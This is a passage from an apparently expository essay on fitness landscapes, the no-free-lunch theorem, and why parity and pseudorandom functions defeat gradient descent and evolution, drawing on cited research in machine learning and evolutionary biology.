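With 16 symbols and four synonyms, learning three levels takes about 16,000 examples in the first case and 262,000 in the second. The measured learning curves had the predicted slopes. Networks with locality but no weight sharing kept up with the convolutional networks at first, then fell behind and improved at the same rate as the transformers.

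The convolutional networks in this comparison had a great advantage because their filters were exactly as wide as the rules. Real sentences do not divide into blocks of equal length. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested how much a built-in tree helps on real text. Their "tree-gram" model combines neighbouring tokens, then combines the results, and so on up to the top of a tree. They compared it with transformers that had the same parameter count, context and number of training steps.

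On TinyStories, the tree-gram did better than shallow transformers at predicting a token from only a few preceding ones. For windows of up to about eight tokens, its predictions were close to the best possible, as estimated from large language models. With longer contexts, deep transformers did better.

The built-in tree therefore matches real language at short range, but the structure transformers learn is better over longer stretches. Das and colleagues caution that they may not have found the best way to train their model. A wider choice of trees would probably not close the gap. When the model could use many tree layouts, it relied mainly on a few, and removing up to 95% of the layouts hardly changed its predictions.

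These results suggest that a built-in assumption saves data when it is correct but limits the network when it is only roughly correct. A transformer needs more data to learn the structure, but it is not limited by the designer's guess. However, all of these experiments are small, and the clearest measurement of the extra data needed comes from artificial languages.

### Is every computable function compositional?

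Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Poggio and colleagues (2025) make a much more general claim in *Position*. They call a function compositionally sparse if it consists of parts that each take only a few inputs, and if the number of parts grows no faster than some power of the number of inputs to the whole function. They prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, and argue that this property explains why deep networks succeed.

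The proof is short. If a computer can calculate a function in a reasonable number of steps, a circuit with a reasonable number of logic gates can calculate it too. Some gates may have many inputs, but a tree of two-input gates can replace each of these. For example, eleven two-input AND gates can replace one twelve-input AND gate. The resulting circuit is a hierarchy of two-input functions.

The theorem is true, and it supports part of the argument from structure. A small circuit is a short description of a function, so nearly all functions have no small circuit. The set of functions with small circuits is also not closed under permutation, because it contains the function that returns the first bit but not most shuffled copies of that function.

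But compositional sparsity is too general to explain why networks learn some functions and not others. If every function we can compute in practice is compositionally sparse, then so are the ones deep networks fail to learn, such as the random hierarchy model without correlations.

Cryptography provides a stronger example. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct functions that anyone with a secret key can compute easily, but that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from random functions without the key. No efficient learner, whatever its architecture, can predict their values on new inputs noticeably better than by guessing. The construction relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that these exist, though nobody has proved it.

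Danhofer and colleagues discuss this result and conclude that compositional sparsity allows a network to represent a function efficiently but does not guarantee that the network can learn it. They list which sparse functions are learnable as an open question.

One way around the difficulty is to show the learner the intermediate results. A gate with two inputs has only four input combinations, so four examples are enough to learn what it does. Someone who provides examples for every gate in a circuit can therefore teach a machine any efficiently computable function, including a cryptographic one. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning step by step. They also suggest that ordinary text is good training material because it often contains such steps. If the conjecture is right, success would also depend on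 the training data, which has to supply the steps.

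## Correlated fitness landscapes and evolution by small mutations

Most offspring differ from their parents by only a few mutations, so evolution mainly tests genotypes (genetic sequences) close to ones that already work. Here the genotypes are the search space and fitness is the objective function. Together with the mutations that connect one genotype to another, they make up a fitness landscape, an idea Sewall Wright introduced in 1932.

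Searching near a successful parent helps only if fit genotypes tend to have fit neighbours. If a mutant's fitness were independent of its parent's, mutation would be no better than picking a new genotype at random. William Dembski has argued that the no-free-lunch theorem counts against evolution, but whether it does depends on how similar neighbouring genotypes are in fitness.

### Landscape correlation

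Landscape correlation measures this similarity. For genotypes that differ by d mutations, it is

R(d) = (average of F(g) · F(g′) − F̄²) / variance of F,

where F is fitness, F̄ is its mean, and the average runs over all pairs g and g′ that are d mutations apart. A correlation of 1 means that such pairs always have the same fitness. At 0, one genotype's fitness gives no help in predicting the other's.

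Suppose fitness values follow a bell curve, those of neighbouring genotypes have a correlation of 0.9, and the parent is three standard deviations above the mean. Its mutants are then 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on average, so mutation without selection would lower fitness. But about 25% of the mutants are fitter than the parent, compared with 0.13% of random genotypes.

### The NK model

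Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows how interactions between genes weaken the correlation. The model has N genes, each with two variants. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and on those of K other genes. For every combination of these K + 1 variants, the model draws the contribution at random, for instance between 0 and 1. Fitness is the average of the N contributions.

When one gene mutates, its own contribution changes, and so do those of the genes that depend on it. On average, K + 1 of the N contributions get new random values and the rest stay the same. The correlation between neighbours is therefore

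R(1) = 1 − (K + 1)/N.

For more mutations, we need the probability that all of them miss the K + 1 genes that determine a given contribution. Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2013), in *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes*, give the result as

R(d) = C(N − K − 1, d) / C(N, d),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table gives values for 100 genes. Its last column repeats the calculation above for a parent three standard deviations above the mean.

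| K | Correlation after 1 mutation | Correlation after 10 mutations | Mutants fitter than the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 42% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 49 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | 4% |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0.13% |

The percentages are for a typical genotype with that fitness. A genotype that evolution has already improved has fewer better neighbours, because selection has used up some of the possible improvements.

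When K = 0, each gene has a better and a worse variant regardless of the other genes, so the landscape has a single peak, which can be reached from anywhere by improving one gene at a time. When K = N − 1, every mutation redraws every gene's fitness contribution, so all fitness values are independent. All shuffled copies of a landscape are then equally probable, which is Igel and Toussaint's condition for all search algorithms to perform equally well on average. The no-free-lunch result therefore holds, and selection on small mutations does no better than blind search.

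The landscape with K = N − 1 also has a huge number of peaks. Each genotype has N neighbours and is the fittest of the N + 1 with probability 1/(N + 1), so 20 genes give about 50,000 peaks. Most are low. *Models of Extinction* points out that averaging many independent contributions pulls fitness toward 1/2, with a standard deviation of 1/√(12N). For 100 genes, a typical peak has a fitness of about 0.57 and the best genotype about 0.8. When K = 0, the single peak typically has a fitness of 0.67. Extensive interactions therefore raise the best possible fitness but lower the fitness that evolution is likely to reach. Kauffman called this the "complexity catastrophe", as *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* recounts.

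A highly correlated landscape can still have many peaks. Suppose 100 genes form ten separate blocks of ten, and each gene interacts with the other nine in its block. The correlation between neighbours is 0.90. But each block has 2¹⁰/11, or about 93, peaks, and any combination of one peak from each block is a peak of the whole landscape, so the landscape has about 5 × 10¹⁹ peaks. Neidhart and colleagues note that the correlation stays the same if each gene interacts with adjacent or randomly chosen genes instead, but the number of peaks and the accessibility of the highest one change.

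### A hundred bits

In the easiest case, the gain over blind search is enormous. Suppose fitness is the number of ones in a 100-bit string. Only one string is best, so blind search again needs about 6 × 10²⁹ evaluations on average.

A very simple model of evolution has one parent and one offspring. The algorithm copies its current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/100, and keeps the copy if it has at least as many ones. Suppose i of the n bits are still wrong. The probability of flipping one of them and nothing else is

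i · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≥ i / (e · n),

so the average wait for an improvement is at most e · n/i evaluations. With 50 wrong bits that is about five evaluations, and with one wrong bit it is 272. Adding up the waits for all values of i gives

e · n · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n),

which grows as e · n · ln n, or about 1,250 for 100 bits. This count even includes the many offspring that are identical to the parent, more than a third of the total.

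The algorithm is fast because selection acts on partial success. A string with 80 ones is fitter than one with 79, so the algorithm can keep each correct bit it finds instead of getting all 100 right at once. If fitness were 1 for the best string and 0 for all others, selection could not favor strings that were closer to the best one.

Evolution suits this problem well, but the optimizer described earlier suits it better. It measures each bit's effect separately and needs only 102 evaluations.

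### Similar neighbours are not enough

Wallace and Aleti (2020), in *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search*, ask when a neighbour of the current solution is more likely than a random solution to be an improvement. They argue that similar fitness among neighbours is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the current solution has fitness 8, half its neighbours have 7 and the other half 9, and 60% of all solutions have 10. A random solution is then an improvement at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a neighbour.

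They therefore add the condition that, beyond the most common value, better solutions are rarer. Sums usually have this property, because many combinations of terms give a middling total but only one gives the maximum. Neighbouring solutions also tend to have similar totals. For example, in a problem with 100 yes-or-no variables and three-variable conditions, flipping one variable affects only about 3% of the conditions.

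Their theorem is that if both conditions hold and the current solution's value is more than halfway from the most common value to the best one, a neighbour is more likely than a random solution to be an improvement. It also assumes that the neighbourhood is not inherently biased toward better solutions. Reaching the halfway point is easy in their examples. In one with 12 cities, random search finds a route that good in fewer than 16 tries on average.

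The similarity of neighbouring solutions breaks the symmetry behind the no-free-lunch theorem. The rarity of high-value solutions does not break it alone, because rarity depends only on how many solutions have each value, and shuffling the values preserves those counts, as Wallace and Aleti prove. Their result covers only the chance of improving at the next step, so a search can still get stuck at a local peak even when both conditions hold.

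### Fitness-distance correlation

Correlation between neighbours also does not guarantee that the slopes lead to the best solution. In the earlier example, swapping the values of the best and worst strings of 20 bits changes only two of about a million values, so it hardly affects the landscape's correlation. But a hill climber then ends up at the opposite end of the search space from the optimum.

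In 1995, Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed a measure that detects this. Fitness-distance correlation is the correlation between a point's fitness F and its distance D from the nearest optimum,

covariance(F, D) / (σ_F · σ_D),

where σ_F and σ_D are the standard deviations. When high values are good, the ideal is −1, meaning that fitness rises steadily as the optimum gets closer. Counting ones gives exactly −1. After the swap, the optimum is the string of zeros, and the correlation is almost +1. McDermott lists fitness-distance correlation among the properties that let a set of problems escape the theorem.

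The measure can mislead in both directions. For example, suppose strings of 20 bits are scored by their number of zeros, except that any string of i ones followed only by zeros scores 20 + i. The best string is all ones. Nearly everywhere else, fitness rises with distance from it, so a climber can solve the problem even though the correlation is above 0.99, which makes it look hopeless. A climber that tries random one-bit changes first goes to the string of all zeros, then adds ones from the left until it reaches the best string. This takes fewer than 500 evaluations on average, compared with about 500,000 for blind search.

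The opposite error occurs when strings are scored by their number of ones, except that the 210 strings one or two flips from the best score 0. The correlation is still about −0.99, but a climber that flips one bit at a time stops at 17 ones and never finds the best string.

Both functions rely on the measure averaging over all points, whereas a climber visits only a few. Calculating the measure exactly also requires knowing where the optimum is, so it is more useful for studying test problems than for predicting success on new ones.

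### The landscape of an antibiotic-resistance gene

Biologists can now measure fitness landscapes instead of inventing them. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) studied the gene for dihydrofolate reductase, the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim inhibits, in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They edited nine neighbouring DNA letters, which encode three amino acids, into nearly all 4⁹ = 262,144 possible combinations. They grew the bacteria together in a low dose of the drug and calculated each variant's fitness from the change in its frequency.

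About 93% of the variants did not work. The researchers kept the working ones and their immediate neighbours, and analysed the largest connected set, which contains 135,178 variants and has 514 peaks. Of these peaks, 408 are less fit than the natural gene and 74 are highly fit, with strong resistance to the drug.

*Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes Wright's worry that, on this kind of landscape, selection would carry a species to the nearest peak while innumerable others were higher. Papkou and colleagues tested this by simulating a million populations from random starting variants. At each step, a fitter mutant took over, until no neighbouring variant was fitter. Although only 14% of the peaks are high, 76.5% of the populations ended on one of these. In more detailed simulations with competing mutants, 73.1% did.

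High peaks in this landscape are easy to reach. Uphill paths lead to a typical high peak from 69% of the 135,178 variants, but to a typical low peak from only 28.

Successful populations took 5.6 steps on average, and a variant has at most 27 neighbours. A climber that checks all neighbours before each step, and once more at the peak, therefore evaluates about 180 variants per attempt. Allowing for failed attempts of similar length, it needs roughly 240 evaluations to reach a high peak, while blind search needs about 1,800. This advantage is far smaller than in the 100-bit example, partly because the search space is so small.

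### Newer measurements

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulation and got almost the same figure, 76.4%. They then ran it on all 261,382 measured variants of the gene, including the non-working ones that the original analysis left out. This landscape has 4,055 peaks, and 69.1% of the simulated populations reached one of the highest 14%.

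Li and Zhang analysed five other published landscapes in the same way, and the results varied widely. Across all six, the share of populations reaching the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4%, for a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, to 96.9%. They also simulated landscapes with no structure, where fitness values were completely random. The share on these was about 25%, only a little lower than for the fluorescent protein.

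In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) studied three proteins that switch genes off by binding to short DNA sequences. They varied eight letters of the sequence and measured how strongly each protein regulated the gene, treating stronger regulation as higher fitness. For each protein, they obtained reliable data for about half to two thirds of the 65,536 possible sequences.

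Both groups also shuffled the fitness values among the genotypes and counted the peaks again. This is the same kind of shuffling as in the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem, according to which every optimizer performs equally when averaged over all possible shuffles. The last column gives the average number of peaks after shuffling.

| Landscape | Genotypes | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
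| Dihydrofolate reductase, all measured variants | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 |
| Dihydrofolate reductase, connected set | 135,178 | 514 | 5,913 |
| Ribosome-binding sequence, *E. coli* | 197,890 | 2,388 | 8,932 |
| Transfer-RNA gene, yeast | 4,176 | 85 | 313 |
| Coronavirus spike protein | 32,739 | 135 | 2,042 |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 8,192 | 75 | 589 |
| Streptococcal protein GB1 | 149,362 | 182 | 2,012 |
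| Binding sites for the protein CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 2,308 |
| Binding sites for the protein Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 2,405 |
| Binding sites for the protein IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 2,373 |

In the first seven rows, the real landscape has less than half as many peaks as its shuffled copies, and sometimes less than a tenth. This corrects a claim by Papkou and colleagues that their landscape has about as many peaks as a maximally rugged one. They estimated the number of peaks in a maximally rugged landscape by multiplying the number of working variants by the chance that a random genotype is a peak. That estimate was too low, because a working variant is fitter than any neighbours that do not work and so is more likely to be a peak than a random genotype is. When Li and Zhang shuffled only the working variants, the landscapes averaged 1,487 peaks, still almost three times the real number.

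The three landscapes of binding sites have nearly as many peaks as their shuffled copies. Only 10% of simulated populations for CRP, 15% for Fis and 13% for IHF reached a peak stronger than the natural binding site, but that is almost three times as many as on the shuffled landscapes. The number of peaks therefore doesn't reliably predict whether selection works. In their review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion and propose judging landscapes by where evolving populations end up.

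The low percentages for binding sites are not directly comparable with the high one for the resistance gene, because Westmann and colleagues counted a peak as high only if it beat a natural site that is already strong. Only 3% to 8% of the peaks do. Li and Zhang point out that measurement errors make landscapes look more rugged than they are, so some peaks in every row may not exist.

Small populations did better on the binding-site landscapes. With 100 individuals instead of the hundred million or more typical of *E. coli*, 18% to 21% reached a high peak, because chance can carry a small population down from a low peak. Motoo Kimura's formula, which *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* also uses, gives the probability that a new mutation takes over a population of N individuals as

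(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where s is the mutation's effect on fitness. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has a 0.3% chance in a population of 100, but practically none in a population of a million.

### Epistasis

The peaks in these landscapes come from epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on the other genes or letters present. In sign epistasis, the same mutation helps in one genetic background and harms in another. A peak can trap a population when two mutations are harmful separately but beneficial together, because selection removes each one before the other occurs.

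According to Srivastava and colleagues, a landscape without neutral mutations can have several peaks only if it contains pairs of mutations that reverse each other's effects. With n peaks, it needs at least n − 1 such cases. But a landscape with many genes can have a single peak even when almost every pair of mutations interacts in this way. Researchers can therefore learn little about the number of peaks by measuring pairs of mutations, and even less about whether evolution can reach the high ones.

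Epistasis also blocks paths to a peak. If five mutations separate a genotype from a peak, they can be acquired in 5! = 120 orders. Without sign epistasis, every step in every order increases fitness. In the landscape of Papkou and colleagues, fitness increases at every step on an average of 21% of the shortest paths with five steps, and on only 1% of those with nine. But the number of possible paths grows quickly with length. Nine mutations can be acquired in 9! = 362,880 orders, so even 1% leaves more than 3,000 usable paths.

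The interactions in this landscape are also fairly simple. The effects of single letters and interactions among two or three of them account for 93% of the variation in fitness. The gene is much closer to an NK model with a small K than to one in which every letter's effect depends on all the others.

### Structure from the genotype-phenotype map

Mutations change DNA, but selection acts on the structures and traits that DNA produces. The genotype-phenotype map, the rule that connects DNA to those structures and traits, can make neighbouring genotypes similar in fitness even if fitness has no pattern across phenotypes.

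RNA is the standard example. An RNA molecule is a string of four kinds of letters. It folds when some of the letters in the string pair, forming paired stems and unpaired loops. Many strings fold into the same shape. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) explains that a mutation in a loop is more likely to preserve the shape than one in a stem.

Genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations form a neutral network. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* (2018) reports that the networks of common phenotypes extend throughout the space of genotypes. A population can therefore change its genotype while keeping its phenotype. If no improvement is available from its current genotype, it can drift along the network until one is.

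In 2022, Sam Greenbury, Ard Louis and Sebastian Ahnert tested how much this helps. They assigned a random fitness to each phenotype in computer models of RNA shapes, protein folds and protein complexes. They then measured navigability, which Srivastava and colleagues define as the average probability that a path without any loss of fitness connects one phenotype to another. Greenbury's team found that populations could reach the fittest phenotypes from almost any other without crossing a fitness valley.

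This result is connected to landscape correlation. If each phenotype's fitness is an independent random draw, two neighbouring genotypes have the same fitness when they share a phenotype and unrelated fitness otherwise. The correlation between neighbours, averaged over such draws, is therefore the share of mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. If 40% of mutations are neutral in this way, the correlation is 0.4. If each genotype instead had its own independent random fitness, the correlation would be 0.

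However, navigability alone does not make evolution faster than blind search. When fitness is random across phenotypes, the fitness of those already seen does not help predict the fitness of a new one. The no-free-lunch result then holds for phenotypes, so two searches that have tried the same number of different phenotypes do equally well on average. A population that drifts along a neutral network spends many of its trials on a phenotype it already has. Neutral networks keep evolution from getting stuck, but to beat blind search, evolution also needs similar phenotypes to have similar fitness, or the phenotypes that mutation produces most often to be useful.

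Iain Johnston, Ard Louis and colleagues argued in 2022 that mutation strongly favours simple and symmetric phenotypes. Symmetric protein complexes are more common in nature than they would be if all possible complexes were equally likely, and the researchers found a similar excess of simple shapes in RNA. Their explanation is that a symmetric structure can use the same part or binding rule repeatedly, so a genotype needs to specify less to build it. More genotypes therefore encode it, and random mutations produce it more often. Roughly, the upper limit on a phenotype's probability falls exponentially with the length of its shortest description.

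This preference for simplicity resembles that of random neural networks, which mostly compute simple functions. Both preferences exist before any selection or training. The preference helps evolution when simple forms work well, but it makes complicated forms hard to find even when they would be fitter. The abundance of symmetric structures in nature is weaker evidence that the preference matches what works well than it may seem, since mutation would produce many of them even if other structures were just as useful.

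### What the measured regions leave out

All of these experiments cover tiny regions of the space of genotypes. The gene for dihydrofolate reductase has about 480 letters, and so around 10²⁸⁹ possible versions, but Papkou and colleagues varied only nine letters. They chose those nine because mutations there often produce resistance in evolution experiments, so finding routes to resistance is less surprising than it would be in a randomly chosen segment.

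The choice of segment can also make evolution look harder than it is. Papkou and colleagues expect a less essential part of the genome to have more working variants and perhaps more uphill paths. Studying a fixed segment also rules out detours through mutations elsewhere in the genome. Li and Zhang note that peaks often become accessible when many letters can vary, even if they are inaccessible when only a few can. The measured success rates could therefore be too high or too low for whole genomes.

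The simulations begin from random variants, most of which do not work, while real populations descend from organisms that survived. Each landscape also describes a single environment, and changing the drug can turn a peak into a slope. Papkou and colleagues discuss a chemically modified version of trimethoprim that does this, since some variants that resist the original drug do not resist the modified one.

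### Improvement without the optimum

Finding the highest peak matters less in evolution than in a search for the best engineering design, because selection favours organisms that do better than their competitors, whether or not a much better genotype exists elsewhere.

Local peaks can be very good by this standard. In the NK landscape with ten blocks of ten genes, a typical peak has a fitness of about 0.64, well below the maximum of nearly 0.8, but only about one random genotype in several million is fitter. A population stuck on such a peak has still adapted, even though it hasn't found the optimum. However, reaching a local peak may take too long, because on some landscapes every uphill path is exponentially long.

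*Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* reports simulations of 10,000 populations on a measured RNA fitness landscape. The populations started among the least fit 5% of variants and took up to ten steps. Their median fitness rose to 92% of the maximum, but only 6% came within 5% of the maximum and none reached it.

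## Problems that have structure but defeat both gradient descent and evolution

Gradient descent and evolution both rely on small changes that produce measurable gains. Some problems have plenty of structure but offer no such gains. In the standard example, someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of 50 bits. The learner sees random strings and is told whether the chosen positions in each one contain an odd number of ones. It must then predict the answer for new strings.

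The function behind the answers is a parity function. Its description is very short, since 50 bits can name the chosen positions and the rest of the program only counts. It is also compositional, because a tree of 24 two-input parts can compute the parity of 25 positions. Hardly any shuffled copies of a parity function are parity functions, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to a problem distribution that contains only parity functions.

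### No credit for a near miss

Suppose the chosen subset has 25 positions and a learner correctly guesses all but one. Its prediction is right when the missing bit is 0 and wrong when it is 1, so it is right half the time, no better than a coin flip.

The same holds for any two different subsets. At least one position belongs to only one of them, and flipping the bit there changes one parity but not the other, so the two parities agree on exactly half of all strings. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that the accuracy of a wrong guess gives no feedback about which of its positions are right.

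A search that tries out subsets and measures their accuracy is therefore optimizing a needle function, in which one subset scores 100% and all others score 50%. If all 2⁵⁰ subsets are equally likely to be the correct one, every search that never repeats a subset needs about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ evaluations on average. The no-free-lunch result holds for these accuracy scores, which are the only information such a search uses, even though it fails for the parity functions themselves.

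### Why the gradient carries almost no information

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that the hints a neural network could get by changing its parameters by tiny amounts are too faint to use. A search through whole subsets would miss these hints.

Let h(x) be +1 if the parity is even and −1 if it is odd, and let p(x) be the network's output. If the loss is half the average squared error, its derivative with respect to one weight is

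average of (p(x) − h(x)) · g(x),

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The unknown subset affects only the average of h(x) · g(x), which is the correlation between g and the target. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations, added up over all 2^d parities of d bits, equal the average of g(x)². Let G² be the sum of those averages over all weights. The part of the gradient that depends on the target then has an average squared length of at most

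G² / 2^d.

With 50 bits, the informative part of the gradient typically has a length of at most G/2²⁵, or about 0.00000003 · G. Rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit numbers are about as large, but sampling noise is a bigger problem. A gradient averaged over n examples is off by roughly G/√n, so it takes about 2⁵⁰ examples for the informative part to stand out in a single gradient.

The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a network that could represent every parity function. Its accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing. The difficulty comes from not knowing which subset of the bits determines the parity. If the task is always the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network can learn it.

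### Gaussian elimination

A method from school algebra solves the same problem easily. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₅₀x₅₀ = y,

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, for example, the strings 110, 011 and 111 might have the answers 1, 1 and 0. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the first to the last gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and the subset consists of positions 1 and 3.

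For 50 bits, the learner needs 50 independent equations, which takes about 52 random examples on average. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) likewise notes that the number of examples only has to grow in proportion to the number of bits, while gradient methods fail at moderate sizes. The learner also needs little computation. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, give the number of steps as proportional to the cube of the number of bits, or about 125,000 for 50 bits.

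Parity therefore has structure that Gaussian elimination uses efficiently but gradient descent does not. Gaussian elimination adds individual examples to one another, whereas standard gradient descent averages over them.

Averaging does have an advantage when some of the answers are wrong, because a single error can spoil the elimination. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the chance that 50 examples are all correct is about one in 1.8 million. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe noisy parity is inherently hard for every algorithm, even when the subset is small.

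### Learning from averages

In the 1990s, Michael Kearns introduced a model of learning that makes this limit precise. The learner makes statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. For each query, it chooses any quantity that depends on an input and its answer, and receives the average of that quantity to within some tolerance. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, notes that most known learning algorithms can work this way, and that Kearns showed how to make any such algorithm robust to random errors in the examples' answers.

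Kearns also proved that parity requires exponentially many queries. The reason is the same as for gradients. The squared correlations between one query and all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. With a tolerance of τ = 0.001, one query can rule out at most a million of the roughly 10¹⁵ subsets, so the learner needs about a billion queries to check them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a proof that gradient methods with approximate gradients fit this model.

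### Evolution as learning from averages

In *Evolvability* (2009), Valiant modeled evolution as also being a form of learning. An organism computes a function from conditions to responses, and its fitness is how often that function agrees with an ideal one across the conditions the organism meets. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) summarizes the formal definition, in which an evolutionary algorithm consists of a set of possible functions and a random mutation rule that turns one into another. A class of functions is evolvable if selection among a reasonable number of mutants gets close to any ideal function in the class within a reasonable number of generations.

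Some functions evolve easily in this model. Suppose a cell should respond only when nutrients A, B and C are all present, and each is present half the time. A cell that responds to A alone is right 62.5% of the time. One that requires A and B is right 87.5% of the time, and one that requires all three is always right. Each correct addition increases fitness, so selection can keep it.

Suppose instead that only 25 of 50 chemicals matter, and the cell should respond when an odd number of those 25 are present. A cell that correctly tracks 24 of them is right half the time, the same as a cell that ignores them all. Valiant showed that such rules, called parity functions, are not evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely.

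Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to learning from correlational queries. In these queries, as *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) defines them, the learner chooses a function φ and receives only the average of φ(x) · f(x), where f is the ideal function. A learner can use them to learn any evolvable class, simply because an organism's fitness is itself such an average. More surprisingly, every class that is learnable this way can also evolve under some mutation rule. The equivalence still holds if the ideal function changes slowly.

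If organisms can give graded responses and fitness depends on squared error, evolution in this model is as powerful as learning from statistical queries in general. In his 2010 paper, Feldman constructs mutation rules that make fitness rise at every stage, a process he notes is closely related to a form of gradient descent. Evolution cannot learn parity in either version of the model.

These theorems are better evidence of what evolution cannot do than of what it can. In the model, evolution fails to learn parity under every efficient mutation rule, but success on a class of functions may require a rule designed for that class, and real mutations may work quite differently.

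### Uphill paths that are too long

Even when a small improvement is always available, reaching the peak may take far too many of them. Consider a landscape on three bits in which the genotypes 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100 have fitnesses from 0 to 7, in that order. Each differs from the next by one mutation, so the only peak is 100. A population that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight genotypes. One that takes the largest improvement reaches the peak in a single step, because 000 and 100 are neighbours. With 20 bits, the same construction requires 1,048,575 steps if the population takes the smallest improvements, but still only one if it takes the largest.

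This is a version of the Klee–Minty cube, one of several hard landscapes discussed in *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024). The paper also identifies a class of landscapes on which the climbing rules rank differently. In this class, the bits can be ordered so that the best value of each depends only on earlier ones. Random uphill steps reach the peak quickly on all such landscapes, but always taking the largest improvement can require exponentially many steps. The better climbing rule therefore depends on the landscape, even when there is only one peak.

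On some other landscapes, no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak in polynomial time, whatever rule it follows. Polynomial time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Artem Kaznatcheev showed this in work published in 2019, according to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*.

*All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) gives a particularly simple example. The landscape is a chain of eight-bit blocks, and fitness is a sum of terms that each involve at most three bits. From one starting point, every uphill path is exponentially long.

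Landscape correlation does not predict this. When fitness is a sum of terms that each depend on at most three of N bits, the correlation between neighbours is at least 1 − 6/N. A chain of 100 blocks has 800 bits, so its correlation is at least 0.99. Climbing from the wrong starting point is hopeless even though neighbouring genotypes have extremely similar fitness.

As with parity, a different algorithm can use the structure. Each block has only 256 possible settings and interacts only with the blocks next to it. So a program can find the highest peak without hill climbing, by going along the chain and recording the best total so far for each way of connecting to the next block.

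Mathematicians designed these landscapes as worst cases, and the exponential paths begin at a specially chosen genotype. A population on a long uphill path also keeps getting fitter. According to the Oxford article, Kaznatcheev's theory is consistent with long-term evolution experiments, in which selection weakens slowly. That is only weak evidence that natural landscapes are this hard, since the pattern could have other explanations. But long paths may also occur in other families of landscapes. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, found that adaptation takes time exponential in the length of the genetic sequence on many landscapes, even ones with broad selection gradients.

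### Pseudorandom functions

Parity and the chain of blocks are hard for some algorithms and easy for others. The pseudorandom functions of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali also have short programs, but without the secret key they are hard for all efficient algorithms if one-way functions exist.

Efficient learners fail on pseudorandom functions because no efficient algorithm can distinguish these functions from random ones. If an efficient learner could predict new answers noticeably better than by guessing, we could train it on some of a function's answers and test it on others. It would beat chance on a pseudorandom function but not on a random one, so the test would distinguish the two, which is impossible by assumption.

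The data contain enough information to identify the key. With a 128-bit key and yes-or-no answers, a wrong key fits 148 answers with probability about 2⁻¹⁴⁸. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, so the chance that any wrong one fits is about one in a million. But finding the right one by trial and error would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. A learner with no time limit and a preference for short programs, like the ideal that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, would find the key, but a real learner with the same preference would run out of time.

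Low Kolmogorov complexity is therefore not enough for the second premise, because it does not limit the time needed to find or run a program.

### Measuring structure within a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that includes such a limit. Among all programs P that run within a time T, they pick the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

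where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. They call |P| the data's epiplexity, which measures learnable structure. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. The output of a pseudorandom generator with a random key has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum entropy, although a short program produces it.

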